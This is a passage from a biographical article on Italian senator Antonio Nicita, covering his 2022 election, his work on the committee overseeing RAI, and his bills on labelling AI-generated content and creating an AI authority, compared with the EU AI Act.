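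The Board had a heavy workload, examining 83 impact assessments in 2021 and 70 in 2022, and was short of members throughout 2022, according to LUMSA's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board* note on that year's report. Members adopt opinions together, so the opinions are not evidence of Nicita's own views. He did not help scrutinise the two digital acts, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020.

### The election of September 2022

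Italy held an early general election on 25 September 2022. The PD's leadership approved its candidates early on 16 August, with three votes against and five abstentions, Blitz quotidiano reported. Places were scarce because a constitutional reform had cut the number of elected members of parliament from 945 to 600. The party left out some established politicians and brought in outsiders, among them the economist Carlo Cottarelli and the virologist Andrea Crisanti. Nicita was also an outsider, though he had older ties to the centre-left through his work for Prodi's government.

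The party put him first on its Senate list for eastern Sicily, a five-seat constituency covering the provinces of Catania, Enna, Messina, Ragusa and his native Syracuse. According to the Quotidiano di Sicilia's *Vademecum Elezioni del 25 settembre* (2022), Italy fills more than a third of its parliamentary seats in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and most of the rest from party lists, in proportion to votes. The lists are closed, so voters choose a party but cannot pick a candidate from its list, and the party's seats go to its candidates in the order it ranked them.

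Nicita therefore needed the PD to win one seat in eastern Sicily, and it did. Stefania Prestigiacomo, a former environment minister with 28 years in parliament, lost her seat despite leading the list of the centre-right party Forza Italia in the same constituency, as SiracusaOggi's *Politiche 2022. Prestigiacomo fuori, eletto Luca Cannata* (2022) reported. Because the lists were closed, the result reflects the PD's support in the area much more than Nicita's personal following.

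The PD took 19.1 per cent of the national vote for the Chamber, against 26 per cent for Giorgia Meloni's Fratelli d'Italia, according to Pagella Politica's *Guida ai risultati delle elezioni* (2022). Minaldi (2022) notes in *Elezioni politiche ed elezioni regionali siciliane del 2022* that the centre-right coalition won about 60 per cent of the seats in both houses without an absolute majority of the votes. Nicita entered the Senate on 13 October 2022 as a member of the opposition.

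He gave up his full-time post in Brussels after less than a year to take the seat. In the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2022* (2023), the Board's chair thanked him and wished him well in the Senate. He kept his title at LUMSA, and PwC Italia still lists him as both a senator and professor of economic policy at the university.

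## In the Senate since 2022: committees, telecommunications and AI

Nicita had spent much of his career on telecommunications and competition, but his first Senate committee was the Fifth, on economic planning and the budget. He voted there as a member on 10 November 2022, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Giunte e Commissioni* (2022). He was not among the four PD senators who voted that day in the Eighth Committee, which covered communications and technological innovation as well as the environment, energy and public works. One of the four, Lorenzo Basso, became the committee's vice-president and later signed two bills on artificial intelligence with Nicita.

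Nicita held no office on the Budget Committee, where his party colleague Misiani held the opposition's vice-presidency. The committee gives opinions on bills that other committees are examining, mainly on their cost and funding. Senato della Repubblica's *Ordine del giorno* (2024), the committee's agenda for one week that September, included benefits for victims of terrorism and lessons on workplace safety in schools. The first meeting that week was the committee's 283rd in less than two years.

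In June 2024 Nicita ran for the European Parliament in the Islands constituency (Sicily and Sardinia). A la Repubblica headline of 5 June called him the "anti-Vannacci" Democrat, after Roberto Vannacci, the general running for the right-wing Lega. It also quoted Nicita as wanting roads and infrastructure instead of a bridge over the Strait of Messina. Voters in European elections can choose individual candidates, so his personal following mattered more than it had under the closed lists of 2022. He did not win a seat and stayed in the Senate.

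### Overseeing the public broadcaster

Nicita's experience at AGCOM was more directly useful on the joint parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster. The committee, made up of 21 senators and 21 deputies, gives RAI general guidelines and sets rules for its coverage of election campaigns. It elected Barbara Floridia of the Five Star Movement as its president on 4 April 2023. The minutes of that first meeting do not list Nicita among the committee's five officers.

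By September he was a rapporteur on RAI's new service contract, which sets out the broadcaster's public duties. He told the committee that the draft departed in some respects from earlier contracts, according to Commissione Vigilanza Rai (2023). At a hearing on 8 May 2024, where Nicita also spoke, RAI's chief executive, Roberto Sergio, described the contract's numerical targets as one of its important innovations. Sergio added that RAI would gradually adopt AI and was already testing it in digitising its archives, according to Commissione Vigilanza Rai's *Audizione dell'Amministratore delegato della RAI e del Direttore generale corporate della RAI* (2024).

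Nicita took his own position in February 2026, when the committee was writing rules for RAI's coverage of a referendum on the judiciary. RAI had to divide its time equally between the two sides and correct any imbalance. Filini, a deputy from Fratelli d'Italia, wanted to make it only "desirable" to correct an imbalance in the same programme and time slot. Where that was difficult, RAI could use another programme with a similar audience.

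Filini said that RAI had reported technical difficulties with the stricter rule. Maria Elena Boschi of Italia Viva replied that looser wording would make the rule ineffective. Nicita argued that the change could backfire by limiting the RAI board's freedom to act and exposing RAI to a claim for losses to public funds. According to the committee's minutes, Filini withdrew the proposal after several members, including Nicita, had opposed it. The committee then approved the rules unanimously.

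By then the committee was doing little other work. Floridia reported the same evening that the parties could not agree on summoning RAI's chief executive or on resuming ordinary business. They were deadlocked over Simona Agnes, the centre-right's candidate to chair RAI, who needed two-thirds of the committee's votes. The opposition would not support her, and members of the majority walked out whenever the election of the chair came up.

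In mid-2026 all the opposition members resigned, and the centre-right members followed, as Biondi reports in *All-out war on the Rai Supervisory Board*. The opposition accused the majority of preventing the committee from doing its job. The majority accused the opposition of exploiting the two-thirds rule to leave RAI without a chair. The majority could have ended the deadlock by finding another candidate, or the opposition could have ended it by accepting Agnes. Every PD member of the committee resigned, including Nicita if he still held his seat.

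### A label for AI-generated content

Nicita was the first signatory of Senate bill 917, which he presented with 20 party colleagues on 19 October 2023. It would have required publishers to tell their audience when AI had produced any part of the content. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Nicita, Basso and colleagues (2023), in *Misure sulla trasparenza dei contenuti generati da intelligenza artificiale*, argued that labelling was too urgent to wait for a complete set of rules. They were worried about disinformation, copyright, defamation and people's control over their own image. They singled out deepfakes, recordings or pictures that AI has manipulated or invented to look authentic.

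The bill defines AI-generated content as any editorial content, including text, video, images and voices, that AI systems create, generate or synthesise "in whole or in part". Anyone publishing or distributing such content, in any medium, would have to put an easily understood label and a visible notice at its beginning and end. The content would also have to carry a watermark built into the material itself. AGCOM would have 60 days after the law takes effect to write the detailed rules, including the penalties and the procedure for reporting and removing unlabelled content.

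A journalist might write a 900-word article about a hospital's finances, ask a chatbot for two paragraphs of background, check them, correct a date and publish the article under her name. Because AI generated part of the article, the newspaper would have to place one notice above it and another below it. An article written entirely by AI could carry the same notices. Readers would learn that the newspaper had used AI, but not which paragraphs it wrote or whether anyone had checked them.

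The watermark is harder for a newspaper to provide. A company that runs a language model can make it favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can later recognise. A newspaper cannot easily add such a pattern to paragraphs it has copied from a chatbot, and each correction by an editor weakens any pattern already there. Yet the bill places the labelling duty on publishers and distributors and gives no specific duty to the companies that build the models. Its introduction also mentions a label "or" a watermark, while the article that would have become law requires both.

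Nicita and his colleagues left other questions to AGCOM. They did not define "editorial content", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a private person's post on a social network. They also did not explain how a radio station should display a visible notice, or where a photograph begins and ends. A spelling checker that uses machine learning might count as generating part of an article if it rewrites a sentence. AGCOM would have had to settle these questions in two months, although it had taken seven months to get from a draft to a final decision on access to Telecom Italia's network.

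Bill 917 expressly provided for penalties, unlike the ban on hate speech that Nicita had dealt with at AGCOM. It set no minimum or maximum and required only that the penalties be proportionate to the violation.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides responsibility differently. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, unless the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. People or organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical works. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.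 The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

The journalist's hospital article would need no visible notice under the AI Act, because she checked the two paragraphs and her newspaper takes responsibility for them. The European rule depends on whether somebody is responsible for the text, which matters more to most readers than the tool used to write it. But it also relies on newspapers to review AI text properly, and readers cannot tell whether an editor spent an hour on an article or ten seconds. Bill 917 is easier to apply in this respect, since it makes no exception for human review. However, if nearly every newsroom comes to use AI for something, nearly every article will carry the label, and readers will probably stop noticing it.

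Neither rule deals with whether a story is true. Nicita's bill would require two labels on a chatbot's accurate summary, but none on the kind of false story he described in *The Market for Truths* if a person invented it without AI. The label does more against deepfakes, which deceive by passing off an artificial recording as a real one. It is less likely to stop people who set out to deceive, because they would leave it off.

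By 28 April 2024, six months after Nicita presented bill 917, the Senate had not debated it. The Senate's file on the bill, which automatically collects the records of any committee or floor debate, contained only the text. The Italian AI law of 23 September 2025 addressed deepfakes by introducing a prison sentence of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without their consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that are likely to deceive.

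### An independent authority for AI

The AI Act also requires each member state to designate national authorities to enforce it. In 2019, while at AGCOM, Nicita wrote an essay on whether the time had come for a digital regulator. On 25 September 2024 he co-signed bill 1245, which would have created a separate authority for AI and neurotechnologies. Basso was the first of its 37 signatories and Nicita the third, so the bill is better evidence that he shared his party's position than that he drafted it himself.

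The PD argued that technologies with such wide effects need a supervisor outside the government's control. Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024), in *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*, compared the proposed authority with Italy's anti-corruption and privacy authorities. They included neurotechnologies, devices that record or stimulate activity in the brain or nervous system, because they expected them to converge with AI. The authority would also protect the integrity of the human brain.

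The authority would have supervised public bodies as well as companies. If a city used software to rank applicants for public housing, a family that thought the ranking unfair could complain to the authority directly. The authority could demand documents and inspect the city's offices. It could order the city to stop a practice that broke its rules, impose a fine, and take provisional measures in urgent cases. It could also set up a national register of the algorithms that public administrations use to make decisions.

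Basso and Nicita's party wanted to choose the three board members, a president and two others, by lot from applicants to a public call. All three would serve a single five-year term. This would have been a sharp break from the way parliament fills AGCOM's board, and would have prevented parties from promising seats to allies.

The government would still have had some influence under the draw. The prime minister's office would have written the call for candidates, and the cabinet would have formally designated the members. The cabinet could also have dismissed an inactive board, but only if the relevant parliamentary committees agreed by a two-thirds majority. The quality of the members would have depended heavily on who checked the applicants, because a draw gives the weakest candidate the same chance as the best.

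Basso and colleagues excluded anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years or had ever sat on the board of another independent authority. Both rules would have excluded Nicita. They also excluded people whose posts in regulated companies during the previous three years created a conflict of interest. That rule might not have applied to Nicita, who was an outside consultant before he joined AGCOM. For three years after leaving, members could not work for companies that the authority had investigated or subjected to specific measures. Members who broke this ban risked a fine of at least €25,000. The maximum was €250,000 or the amount the company had paid them, whichever was greater.

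The authority would have started with 50 permanent staff and cost €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year from 2026. Online service providers with a turnover above €50 million would have funded it with a levy of 0.035 per cent of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would have owed €350,000, and raising €15 million would have required a combined turnover of about €43 billion. The levy would have made the authority less dependent on the government's yearly budget. But it fitted the authority's remit poorly, because a large online shop would have paid whether or not it used AI, while a bank or a hospital that relied heavily on AI might have paid nothing.

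The bill's definition of AI was also out of date. Like the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021, it covered software built with statistical estimation, search or optimisation methods. The final act, already in force when the PD presented its bill, describes AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output and can operate with some autonomy. Under the PD's wording, a program that plans delivery routes with a standard optimisation method could have counted as AI, which would have left an authority with 50 employees a great deal of ordinary software to supervise.

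The government chose two existing agencies instead. Under the Italian AI law, AgID, the agency for digital administration, accredits and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, supervises the systems in use and can carry out inspections and impose penalties. The practical argument for this choice is strong, because both agencies already had staff and technical knowledge, while a new authority would have had to recruit a board and employees before starting inspections.

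The PD's objection is most persuasive where the government itself uses AI. The government appoints the heads of AgID and ACN, so an official who finds a fault in a ministry's software may have to confront the people who chose his director. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially. The agencies must therefore be able to rule against the government, though the Act does not oblige a country to create a new body. Bill 1245 would have kept both agencies and required them to cooperate with the new authority.

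The two bills that Nicita signed also gave AGCOM different roles. Bill 917 put it in charge of labelling AI content, while bill 1245, eleven months later, listed it among the bodies required to assist the new authority. Neither bill specified who would handle a deepfake broadcast on television, which would have concerned both regulators.
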